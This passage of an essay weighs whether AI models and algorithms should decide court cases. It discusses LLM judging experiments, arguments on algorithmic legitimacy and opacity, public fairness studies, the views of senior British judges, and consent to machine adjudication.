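| Car accident | 61 US judges, GPT-5 | The result that the law appeared to require |
| Law against justice | Laypeople, legal professionals, three models | No single answer; researchers compared models with people |
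| Sentencing | 123 retired judges, GPT, Gemini, Claude | The judges' average sentence |
| Polish exam | Several models | Human examiners' marks |
| Bail in Texas | 21 magistrates | Nothing; researchers measured predictability and agreement |

A decision can agree with the law as earlier cases state it, with what other judges would do, or with what would be morally best, and it can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. The judges who awarded the injured passenger full compensation, where the law seemed to cap it, were wrong by the legal standard but did much the same as many of their colleagues. They may have been morally right if the cap was unfair to people with serious injuries, or morally wrong if respecting a legislature's decision matters more.

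An average is a particularly odd benchmark for sentencing. Suppose half the judges would give an offender three years and the other half nine. A model that always answers six years, the average, would score perfectly for accuracy and consistency, even though no judge thought that sentence right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* calls its average a conservative benchmark, and it is hard to think of a much better one. But a high score shows only that a model's answers fall near the middle of the judges' differing sentences.

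None of these experiments measured decisions against a moral ideal, since the researchers would have had to defend one first. Agreement with the law is the natural alternative, and models have done best on it. But scoring a decision as legally right or wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with, and judges exercise discretion where the law does not supply one.

Under the standard in the accident case, a judge had to decide which connections between the dispute and a state mattered most. Posner and Saran scored any departure from the apparent answer as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done, but they acknowledged that some of the judges who departed from it may have been using discretion that the standard gave them. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard could mean that it judged the connections well or that it treated the standard like a rule, and scoring against an answer key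 cannot show which. Katz and Zamir's experiments give some reason to suspect the second, because the models they tested followed whichever value their instructions named and dropped the other.

### Whether sympathy is the judges' error

Posner treats the models' formalism as a possible weakness. Law students are formalists too, so he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison proves little, because students also lack experience, patience and authority, any of which could explain why nobody wants them as judges. They might still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable.

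On the opposite reading, the judges in the experiments made a mistake. Spamann and Klöhn describe the defendant's characteristics as legally irrelevant and, in their later paper, call the effect of sympathy "bias". An appeal court usually has to decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly. The answer does not depend on whether the defendant is pleasant, and his victims could fairly complain if it did. A court that favors sympathetic people will also tend to be harsher on those who are awkward, foreign or badly dressed.

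The judges' written reasons did not mention the man's character, which supports this reading. Hart thought that an exercise of discretion had to be justifiable on principle. If the judges had thought that the man's character was a good reason to rule for him, they could have said so and let a higher court assess it. They may not have known that it affected them, but if so, it is even harder to describe their decisions as a wise use of discretion.

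A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, allows for both readings and suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing. This could be true if sympathy makes a judge look harder for a legal argument that turns out to be sound. When the precedent was weak, a judge could lawfully decide either way, so reluctance to uphold a decision against a sympathetic defendant might have led some judges to a respectable interpretation they would otherwise have missed. But if so, the unsympathetic defendant was entitled to the same interpretation and was less likely to get it.

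The case against the judges therefore looks stronger in the war crimes appeal than in cases where personal circumstances bear on the standard the judge has to apply. A painter in hospital has a reason for filing late, however likeable he is, and a magistrate who distinguishes a bruised ankle from a beaten child is assessing danger. A model that ignored those facts would also be making an error, but the war crimes experiment could not detect that error because the only personal facts it varied were ones the researchers considered irrelevant. A better test would vary relevant and irrelevant personal facts in the same file, to see whether judges or models can give weight to the painter's hospital stay while ignoring his charm.

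## The argument that rule by algorithm is illegitimate

A program that decided cases more accurately than any judge might still have no right to decide them. Courts can take people's money and lock them up. Political philosophers call a way of making such decisions legitimate if it gives the court the right to impose them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argued that growing reliance on algorithms puts that right at risk. He was worried about opacity, which he distinguished from the more familiar worry about privacy. The homeowner in the painter's case could agree to all the data the court collects about her and still not know why she lost.

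### The argument and its model

Some philosophers judge a procedure's legitimacy only by its results, such as less crime, while others consider only the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and take part. Danaher thinks both matter, because either view alone leads to odd conclusions. The first would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and the second would let it defend a process that clearly led to bad decisions, as long as it treated everybody with respect.

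People who care mainly about results face a problem that Estlund raised in his work on epistocracy, or rule by the knowers. Danaher restates Estlund's argument roughly as follows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and they are a test of whether the procedure is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes those are.
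3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore public decisions are more likely to be legitimate when an elite of knowers makes them.

Estlund rejects this conclusion. He holds that a legitimate procedure must also be justifiable to people by reasons they can understand, and experts can't always provide such reasons, even when they are right.

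Danaher's own argument, which he modelled on Estlund's, is shorter:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the loss with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode, so a worker who needs a particular book has to follow a route the software plots. The workers know that the system's purpose is efficiency, but they can't find their way around without it. Danaher expects public decision-making to go the same way, moving from programs that are easy to follow to ones nobody can understand.

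The word "threatens" leaves room for a system to remain legitimate. If legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, a loss of understanding counts against a system, but much better results could outweigh it.

### Whether people must be able to understand a decision

Danaher thinks it isn't enough to tell taxpayers that an audit program picks out likely tax evaders, because a state that respects its citizens as moral equals can't justify coercing them with only a general assurance that its system works. Citizens must be able to examine the factors the system relies on, though not every line of code. He doesn't say how much detail is enough. For the homeowner, a reasonable minimum would be to know which defences the court considered and what evidence would have changed the result.

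The philosopher Lazar similarly argues that, with rare exceptions, people exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act.

Courts have a further reason to insist on participation. Lon Fuller thought that adjudication was special because it lets the affected party present proofs and reasoned arguments. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) pairs this with Jeremy Waldron's view that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own perspective on how a rule applies to them. Participation in this sense requires that the homeowner's complaint about the streaks could have affected the outcome, not that she vote on the court's software. Her complaint couldn't have affected the outcome if the online form had no box for bad work.

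*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* offers two answers to the objection that the public has already participated, through the legislature that passed the laws governing the software. Legislators can't foresee how a system will develop, and having to justify a particular system forces the people who run it to spell out its goals. Robodebt supports the first answer, since the proposal that went to the Australian Cabinet didn't mention the averaging the scheme depended on.

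Still, a strict requirement of comprehension and informed participation is too demanding. Few people understand how a tax office decides anything, with or without computers, so most government decisions would be illegitimate. Chomanski (2022) therefore proposes a weaker requirement, under which a lack of comprehension and informed participation is a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so. This weaker requirement is more plausible, and it is probably all that Danaher's mixed view needs.

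### Whether judges are any easier to understand

Whether algorithms limit comprehension depends on what they are compared with, and the obvious comparison is with judges. The judges in the 2016 war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, although it appears to have affected their decisions. Chomanski cites older research with similar results. In a 1975 study of bail, judges said they weighed a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that people who complain about opaque machines often compare a real machine with an ideal judge.

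An inspectable program can be clearer than a judge. Anyone who has the code can check how a court calculated interest on €800, so the claim that algorithms reduce comprehension is false for simple coded rules. A court can also run a more complicated program twice, changing only the homeowner's name, to see whether the name affects the result. It can't test a judge this way because the judge would remember the first hearing.

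But a judge's written reasons are useful even when they leave out something that influenced her. The losing party can challenge the justification they give, and an appeal court can set the decision aside if that justification fails. A person might therefore want to understand two things: what caused a decision and what is supposed to justify it. Judges normally provide the justification, but their account of the cause is much less reliable.

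A language model's written reasons have the same limits. The paragraph about the streaks may not tell the homeowner what produced the result, so it doesn't meet Danaher's demand that she be able to examine the factors the system relies on. It may be enough if she wants a justification she can answer, as long as somebody with authority over the case will change the order when she shows that the justification is wrong. Without such a person, a model could replace each refuted paragraph with another and leave the order unchanged. Reading judgments one at a time also wouldn't reveal a bias spread across thousands of them, so somebody would have to test the model to find it.

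Another proposal is to tell people what would have changed the outcome, without explaining how the system works. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned twice as much. Sandra Wachter and colleagues suggested that researchers could generate such explanations even for systems whose workings nobody can follow. Chomanski objects that judging whether an explanation is accurate takes technical skill, so people without that skill still face a problem of comprehension. That is true, but checking an explanation is a smaller task than understanding the whole system, and an independent tester could do it for everyone.

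### Whether accuracy and fairness can make up for the loss

Some opaque systems may be worth having anyway. Danaher gives the example of a program that finds tax evaders better than officials do. Revenue agencies often have too few staff, and uncollected tax means worse public services, so such a program can do a lot of good.

The benefits may include fairer procedures as well as better results. Tal Zarsky argued that automation protects minorities by limiting the role of human intuition, and with it unconscious bias. He suggested that some of the unease about algorithms might come from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Danaher discusses this argument without endorsing it, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could reduce bias. If so, people who value fair procedures have reason to want algorithms as well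 as to distrust them.

Chomanski goes further, with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who must decide whether you are guilty of a crime. Ideally, she would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her reasons honestly. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she wants to please the nobles. Suppose she takes advice from a sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that the advice makes Oona's verdicts more accurate. This seems like an improvement, and it resembles a judge using an opaque risk score.

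In the next story, Oona develops a skill of her own that she can't put into words. Some verdicts just feel right to her, and they usually are, so she becomes more accurate than she was with the sage's advice. Chomanski expects readers to welcome this too. In the last story, Oona has no such skill but reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski argues that if it was acceptable for Oona to rely on a skill she couldn't explain, it should be acceptable for her to rely on the sage, and by analogy for officials to defer to a more accurate machine.

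A queen is an odd model for a court because nobody can appeal her decisions. If a judge wrote that a defendant's guilt just felt right, an appeal court would probably overturn the conviction, however good the judge's record. A reader who agrees with that outcome will reject the story about Oona's unexplained skill even before the sage takes over.

The stories also depend on guilt being a matter of fact that auditors could in principle check. Auditors could not measure how accurately a program decides whether streaks in a hallway show a lack of reasonable care, at least in the cases that Hart thought the law leaves open. The case for accepting opacity in return for accuracy is therefore strongest where judges have the least discretion.

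### Four ways to keep people involved

The writer Evgeny Morozov wanted citizens to resist algorithmic government and even sabotage it. Danaher thinks this would be hard, because the technology is everywhere, and would throw away its benefits. He considers four ways to keep both the algorithms and human participation, but doubts any would work alone.

The most familiar response is human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions when Danaher wrote, but the reviewer may be unable to understand the system. If the law allowed only systems that people can understand, most citizens and judges would still need experts to explain them, and Danaher fears that this would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. He accepts that people already rely on experts but sees this as a compromise to avoid where possible. He may be too pessimistic about courts, which have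 long experience of experts who contradict each other and answer questions in public. An expert can explain how "divide annual income by 26" affects a casual worker without making the decision.

The second proposal, which Danaher had made in an earlier paper, is to enhance people's abilities with drugs or brain implants that might improve memory and reasoning or reduce bias. But raising everyone to the level of the cleverest people alive wouldn't help them follow a calculation over billions of pieces of data. It would at most narrow the gap between ordinary citizens and experts. The technology is also largely speculative, and the rich might get it first.

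A third idea is for citizens to watch the authorities, which its supporters call sousveillance, or watching from below. Someone who records her dealings with an official can prove what he told her. This helps against a dishonest official, but a recording of a screen that shows "82%" doesn't explain the number.

Finally, each person could have an algorithmic partner, a private assistant that explains the state's algorithms to her. Danaher objects that large organisations hold most of the data and that somebody else would have to build the assistant, so people would still depend on experts. He also doubts that it would help them understand the algorithms. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but top players could handicap such a team because they second-guessed the machine too readily, so success seemed to require deferring to it. Some philosophers of mind would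 reply that a device a person relies on can become part of her mind. Danaher answers that using a calculator doesn't make anyone consciously understand the calculation, and he thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. He also considers merging human brains with computers, but that is even more speculative and might leave no separate individuals whose participation could matter.

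The idea of a partner has held up better than the others, because the homeowner can now ask a chatbot to explain a court order and draft an objection at little or no cost. This helps her take part in the case, though she would be trusting one opaque system to explain another.

Danaher's best hope is that the law will permit only systems the ablest people can understand, and that enhancement will bring everyone else up to their level. He isn't optimistic that enhancement will arrive in time.

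### Who can afford to understand

The people a system affects may be unable to understand it in practice, even if anyone could in principle. Chomanski imagines a city council that must consult the public before it changes a law. It invites everybody to a meeting but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. The council can't honestly claim to have consulted the public, and he thinks a government that publishes its code is in a similar position if most people can't afford to learn to read it.

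Many people also have little reason to learn about algorithms. One vote hardly ever changes a policy, so political scientists consider it rational for voters to stay ignorant of most policies. When some cities let residents take part in planning through mapping software, participation didn't rise, probably because learning the software took more effort than it seemed worth. Most voters will never encounter the programs that assess child abuse or help decide who stays in jail before trial. The people who do are often poor and least able to spare the resources to learn about them. Chomanski considers teaching those communities about algorithms, but doubts that this would work or that an informed minority would sway elections.

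Despite this, he ends up closer to supporting algocracy than opposing it. Real voters don't understand government decisions made without algorithms either, so they may have little to lose. The main question should then be whether algorithms improve results.

That reasoning fits voters better than the parties to a case. The homeowner may never have wondered how courts work, but with €800 at stake she has reason to find out why she lost. In a hearing, she could have raised the point about the streaks and heard the judge's answer without any technical training. She loses that chance if an opaque system replaces the hearing, no matter how little the average voter knows about courts.

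### Whether opacity is the real problem

People accept many opaque decisions, such as secret ballots and, in many countries, jury verdicts given without reasons. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because of the violations of duties and rights that follow from it. If a judge rules for a painter against a homeowner and refuses to say why, then on this account she acts wrongly because she owes the homeowner reasons, which the homeowner needs in order to appeal.

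Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. A program that gives no reasons hasn't neglected an obligation, because it never had one. The standards of legitimacy that philosophers developed for human government therefore apply to algorithms with less force. People who think algocracy is illegitimate need a different argument, although this doesn't make algocracy legitimate.

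The conclusion is most worrying for a society governed by an algorithmic system. A court that merely uses software still has all its duties, and the homeowner's right to reasons is a right against the court. If the court adopts a program that leaves it unable to give reasons, the court has wronged her, even though the program hasn't. So Volkov's account of why opacity matters can support Danaher's worry about courts. The difficulty returns if responsibility is so divided among developers, managers and judges that none of them owes her an answer.

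The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) suggests that rule by algorithm is also illegitimate because it removes places where people can contest and resist what the state does. Without them, orders pass directly from the few people in charge to everyone else. An official who clicks "approve" alone in a cubicle provides only formal human control. On this view, even a completely transparent program could be dangerous, because it would carry out an unjust order that some clerks or judges might have refused. Officials can also resist good laws, as many in the American South did after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. According to the essay, heavier reliance on algorithms may still be defensible in systems such as Albania's public procurement, where corruption is a recognised problem.

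### Legitimacy and public acceptance

None of these arguments depends on what the public thinks of algorithms, since people can hate a decision that a court has the right to impose and can support a court that is fraudulent. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy, and that they confuse different standards for judging power.

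Acceptance matters partly because people are more likely to obey the law when they think it is fair. Flórez Rojas distinguishes between whether a court's authority is justified, whether people trust the court, and whether it deserves their trust. She argues that people who can't examine or challenge a court's software have to rely on trust, so opacity makes trust both more important and harder to keep. After comparing laws and cases from Mexico, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, she concludes that trust erodes when systems are opaque, when courts delegate decisions without control, or when software inherits bias from its data. She proposes that courts assess such tools for transparency, responsibility, understanding, social justice and timely oversight. Her study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much each of these failings reduces trust.

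Chen and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings before a human or an AI judge. According to the National Center for State Courts (2023), the cases were about a refund for a damaged camera, bail before a trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the person before the judge lost each time. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. However, a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and an AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could be rated about as fair as a human judge who didn't. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison favours the AI judge, since a human judge could hold a hearing too, but it is realistic for courts that have no time for one.

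Participants seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they thought a human would let the person speak or understand his point of view. If that is right, this preference could weaken as evidence of machines' accuracy accumulates, and Fuller's idea of participation may matter less to the public than to philosophers. But this analysis was exploratory, and people's reactions to reading about a stranger's camera are a poor guide to how they would react to losing their own case.

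Henning and Langenbach report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer. This should worry anyone who uses a language model in court, because the reasons it gives may make a decision more acceptable without showing what produced it.

The newest experiments point to a similar danger with human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. This time, some of the decisions came from a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The judge with 54 seconds for each draft order might therefore satisfy the public about as well as one who read the file. The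 researchers call this risk "human-washing", since nominal oversight can make a badly flawed system look legitimate.

The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. A court that looked only at average approval would miss Black liberals' remaining doubts, which would be justified if the reviewer did little more than sign off.

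## Which decisions should stay with human judges

Surveys can't show which decisions need a human, because even nominal oversight may satisfy the public, so the choice has to be justified by argument. A reserved decision is one that law or principle requires a human to make. Some statutes already reserve decisions, but a statute can reserve too many or too few.

The easiest argument for human judges is that machines make mistakes, but it is also the least durable. A court that relied on it alone would have to hand each kind of case over to a program as soon as the program made fewer mistakes in such cases than judges did. A lasting argument has to hold even if the program decides as well as a good judge.

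### What the rule of law asks besides a correct result

The philosopher John Tasioulas makes an argument of this kind in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks the debate about replacing judges focuses too much on output, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglects how they are reached. In his view, courts should also be able to explain a decision, somebody should be answerable for it, and there should be reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. A program could award the painter the €800 the law gives him and still meet none of these requirements.

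Good process takes time, however, and the rule of law also requires accessible courts. A carefully explained judgment does little for a painter who dropped his claim because the hearing was two years away. Human judges' written reasons can fall short too, so it is fair to compare AI adjudication with the process people get now. Tasioulas's position allows for this comparison, since he doesn't conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

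### Someone to answer for the decision

Sir Colin Birss, an English judge, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and said he was "taking full personal responsibility" for what he put in it, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A program can't take responsibility in this way. Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, adds in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that British judges swear an oath and practise a vocation, whereas a few mostly American companies own the AI platforms and owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. He admits that he wants human judges to stay useful.

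It is less clear what a judge's responsibility consists of. In common-law countries, a litigant generally can't sue a judge for deciding a case wrongly, and a government can't easily dismiss her for it, because either would threaten her independence. When an appeal court overturns her decision, she keeps her job. Her answerability mostly gives the homeowner reasons and a right of appeal, and a court could offer both after an automated order. It could also name an official responsible for the program, much as a hospital has someone responsible for its scanners.

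That official could answer for the program's error rate. But to say why the streaks in this hallway show a lack of reasonable care, she would have to look at the photographs and form a view, and then she would be deciding the case herself. When €800 is at stake, it may be enough that somebody will do this if the homeowner asks. It isn't enough when a court tells a man that he deserves four years in prison, because somebody ought to believe that before he goes.

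### Judge and judged in each other's place

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), looked for a defence of human judgment that would still hold as technology improved. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft could be on trial herself next year, so she judges him as an equal, and the verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. A program can't go to prison or lose a flat, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots are also defendants.

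The argument doesn't depend on people who could be evicted deciding evictions more accurately, so it is hard to refute with test results. Its weakness is that judges could seldom end up in the position of the people they judge. A judge who owns her house outright will never face eviction for unpaid rent, and few judges will ever claim asylum. One reply is that the same law binds her, however unlikely she is to be judged under it. But it also binds the legislators who authorise a program and the managers who run it. If being subject to the law is enough, people can meet the requirement without deciding individual cases.

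The legislator does not have a particular person in front of her, so the argument seems to depend on an encounter with such a person as well as a shared law. Many courts long ago gave up that encounter for small claims that they decide on paper.

Some judges make a related argument about mercy. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) that machines can't actually show mercy or sympathy, though developers can train them to mimic human qualities. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote in June 2026 that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies" (quoted in Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

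Mercy involves more than a shorter sentence. Someone entitled to impose the full penalty considers what the offender did and chooses to impose less. This is true even though the prisoner may not care whether anyone felt sympathy, and sympathy is unevenly distributed, as the war crimes experiment suggested. A program that subtracts two years because the file mentions a sick mother is instead giving a standard reduction, which anyone else with a sick mother should also get.

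### Judging as a social practice

In *Re-engineering Justice?* (2019), John Morison and Adam Harkens doubt that computers could reproduce judging at all, because they see the legal process as essentially social. On this view, judges, lawyers, parties and the public work out what the law requires by arguing with each other, and a judgment is one contribution to that argument. A program trained on judgments has the written record of those contributions but takes no part in the argument that produced them.

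This may well describe courts correctly, but it doesn't show that they have to stay as they are. Practices change, sometimes faster than the people in them expect. Vos remembers a school debate about whether anyone would ever accept speed cameras, when the prevailing view was that nobody would. In the later *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) says that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. In those 54 million disputes, people seem content to do without any social practice of judging.

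An eBay buyer who loses can still go to court, though, and the state can enforce the court's order. Vos similarly argues that a computer may make an administrative decision, such as calculating someone's pension, because that person can challenge the result before a judge, but a judicial decision is "the end of the road". The social argument therefore supports having a human somewhere in the system more strongly than having one at every stage.

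### Law that people develop for themselves

When a judge decides a case that existing law leaves open, later courts may follow her decision. Many people think that those who make rules this way should belong to the society that has to live under them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) gives this as one of five reasons for keeping human judges, since legal principles will have to adapt as human culture does. A year earlier, Vos had warned that the law's development could be "stultified" if machines made every decision. He also asked what would happen if two machines reached opposite answers.

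Two judges can also disagree, and a higher court then chooses between them. A better objection is that hardly any cases develop the law. If humans kept the appeals on new points, machines could handle the thousands of routine claims without making law, and legislatures could correct whatever went wrong. Appeal judges are also an odd choice to represent everyone who lives under the law, since in most countries they are few and unelected.

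But cases that raise new points of law are rarely marked as such. The claim against the painter with the spraying robot would look like any other €800 dispute until somebody noticed that the usual standard of care might not fit. A program could settle it by treating the robot like a brush, and no appeal court would learn of it unless the loser complained.

Appeal judges also need to develop their skills on simpler cases. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in November 2026 that judges' "critical faculties will atrophy" if machines take over their research, analysis and writing, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. This is a reason to leave some routine cases with humans even where a program would decide them well, though the parties would wait longer for the sake of a judge's training.

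### The case for judging by results

Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should assess a judicial opinion by how persuasive it is, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the test he proposes, evaluators read opinions by human judges and by a program without knowing which is which. If they find the program's opinions as persuasive as an average judge's, the program is good enough to do the job.

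This is awkward for critics. If a reader finds an opinion correct and well argued but changes her mind on learning that a machine wrote it, she ought to be able to say what she has learned about the case. An answerability theorist would reply that she has learned something about the court, not the case. That answer is reasonable, but it may not persuade a painter who was happy with the opinion.

According to Vos, experiments in some countries have found that machines can give equally compelling reasons for and against the same result. If a model can write one persuasive judgment for the painter and another for the homeowner, each would pass Volokh's persuasiveness test on its own, and the test wouldn't show which one the court should issue. Volokh could have evaluators read both versions before they choose, but then the evaluators would be deciding the case.

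Aziz Huq finds in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a general right to have a human decide is not supported by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for individual treatment, or harm to third parties. He argues that people would usually do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would take account of privacy, discrimination and fair procedure.

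Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision are convincing, because human decisions are often inaccurate, hurried and poorly explained. His substitute fits some cases much better than others. A risk score is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the harm happens, but calibration wouldn't have settled the disagreement between the two bail judges. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy or equal treatment. So Huq's argument undermines a blanket rule against machine decisions, but it doesn't show that machines should make the value judgments.

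### The people who get no hearing

Careful human judgment takes time, and people wait longer for decisions as a result. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that British tribunals hearing administrative appeals have record backlogs. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium civil claims, because people without lawyers can now use a chatbot to draft a passable claim for free. A judge takes far longer to read such a claim than the few seconds a program takes to draft it. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more civil judges, particularly while the criminal courts also have a backlog. The civil courts once ran a surplus of about £100 million a year, but the pandemic eliminated it.

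Suppose tradespeople bring 1,000 valid claims and 1,000 unfounded ones. The judges have time to hear 600 of each and decide 95% of those correctly, and the other claimants give up. A program decides all 2,000 claims and gets 90% right.

| | Judges | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims that succeed | 570 | 900 |
| Unfounded claims that succeed | 30 | 100 |

The program is less accurate, but it gets 330 more people the money they are owed. It also makes 70 more people pay money they don't owe. It does more good than harm unless a wrong order is more than about 4.7 times as bad as an unpaid debt (330 divided by 70). A quick human hearing could spare some of those 70 people, and hiring more judges could get some of the 330 paid without the program. A court that rejects the program and changes nothing else is choosing to leave the 330 unpaid, and people who defend human judgment on principle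 don't always count them.

### What British judges would hand over

Several senior British judges have said in public what they would let machines decide, and they disagree. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, places decisions on a spectrum from mechanical ones, such as the amount of a pension or of damages for an injury, to ones he calls peculiarly human, such as whether to remove a child from its parents, turn off a life support machine, or treat a murderer more leniently because the victim had provoked him. He says three factors should determine where machines are acceptable: people's confidence in the technology, the extra cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights.

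At the time, Vos thought most people would find it inconceivable that society would let a machine decide the peculiarly human cases. By May 2025, Vos called that statement "perhaps too unequivocal", since some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a dispute over custody or the end of a life. If people differ about which decisions need empathy, a list of peculiarly human cases can't be based on what everybody would accept.

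Vos's later speeches rely more on consent and less on the type of case. In April 2026, he predicted that programs would soon decide routine cases as reliably as judges, at first only where the parties agreed. He thought that people should give up a human decision only knowingly and after legislation, and that human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about basic rights. In August, he suggested that personal injury damages and share valuations might be among the first cases handed to machines, and thought people would probably come to accept machines deciding small disputes at first instance. He also asked whether a final appeal to a human judge should remain in every case. In February he had said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), so he now seems to regard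 the details of that role as open.

Briggs argues that the public, which pays for the courts, should decide whether people or robots resolve disputes. He calls this a "democratic question", not one for judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human where liberty, a home, access to children or financial ruin was at stake. He expects the boundary between these cases to move over time.

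Briggs, himself a judge, is right that the public, not judges, should decide how much work judges keep, provided that the majority can't vote away the hearings of a minority it never expects to join. Most taxpayers will never face eviction, and they might happily vote for a cheap program to handle those who do. A majority can choose how to fund courts, but one purpose of courts is to protect people whom the majority would rather not spend money on.

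Sumption goes further than the others in defending human judges. According to Scottish Legal News, he accepts AI for managing large volumes of material but thinks it should never displace the judge, partly because people won't accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as from a person. The fairness experiments support him only in part, since a barely attentive human was enough to close the gap.

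Sales is more willing to experiment. Hilborne reports that he suggested AI might act as a specialist decision-maker at first instance in areas such as planning, regulation and welfare, with a human court to review its decisions. He also named low-value civil disputes as an obvious area in which to test AI, but called serious criminal cases "plainly a very different matter". Janes (2026) reports in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, saw scope for AI to decide simple traffic and parking disputes.

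None of this is official policy. As the judiciary's lead judge for AI, Birss issued a position statement saying that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", Legal Cheek reported in October 2026. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about which cases are routine enough to leave to AI.

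### When consent is enough

Consent answers several objections to machine judges. If the painter and the homeowner both choose a program, nobody has imposed an unexplained decision on either of them. People already give up court hearings by agreeing to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles their dispute. In December 2025, an American arbitration body announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are below a certain value and decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each draft award. Vos sees no reason of principle why competent commercial parties shouldn't agree to this. According to Hilborne, Sales notes that European human rights law already recognises an informed and voluntary waiver of fair trial rights.

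It is hard to give people a real choice between a judge and a program. An injured cyclist who can't work may face a wait of two years for a judge or ten minutes for a program. If she chooses the program because she can't pay her rent, she has consented in a sense, but mostly because the courts are slow. The insurer on the other side has the money to wait, so it can choose freely. A court could reduce the pressure on her by guaranteeing a human hearing within, say, three months, but it would then have less need of the program.

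Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, because it gives each party a veto. The painter wants his money soon, but the homeowner loses nothing by waiting and may hope that he gives up, so she insists on a human judge. The claimants who most need the quick procedure would then be unable to use it.

Vos also seems to expect two different things of consent. In August 2026 he asked for consent that people give "freely and fully informed", but in April he had predicted that agreement would "rapidly become automatic" as people saw how quick and cheap machines were. Automatic consent is like agreeing to a website's terms and conditions. To be informed, the homeowner would at least have to know how often the program errs in cases like hers, whether it can consider streaks, and what she can do if she loses.

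Some decisions also affect people who haven't agreed to anything. According to The New Indian Express' *Round-the-clock justice*, Indian Supreme Court judge Joymalya Bagchi proposed round-the-clock AI courts for couples who agree to divorce. That seems sensible for a childless couple who have already divided their belongings, since little is left to judge, but less sensible for a couple with children.

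### Six cases compared

The arguments suggest five criteria: how much is at stake, how much of the decision is a value judgment, whether a court can undo the decision, whether the parties can consent, and whether the case raises a new question of law. Six kinds of case show where these criteria conflict.

| Case | Stakes | Value judgment | Can a court undo it? | Can the parties consent? | New law? |
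|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking penalty | Small | Little, unless the driver has an excuse | Yes, with a refund | Yes | Rarely |
| Personal injury damages | Often large | Some | Mostly | Yes, if delay doesn't force them | Rarely |
| Eviction with a hardship plea | Very large for the tenant | A great deal | Seldom | The tenant's consent is doubtful | Sometimes |
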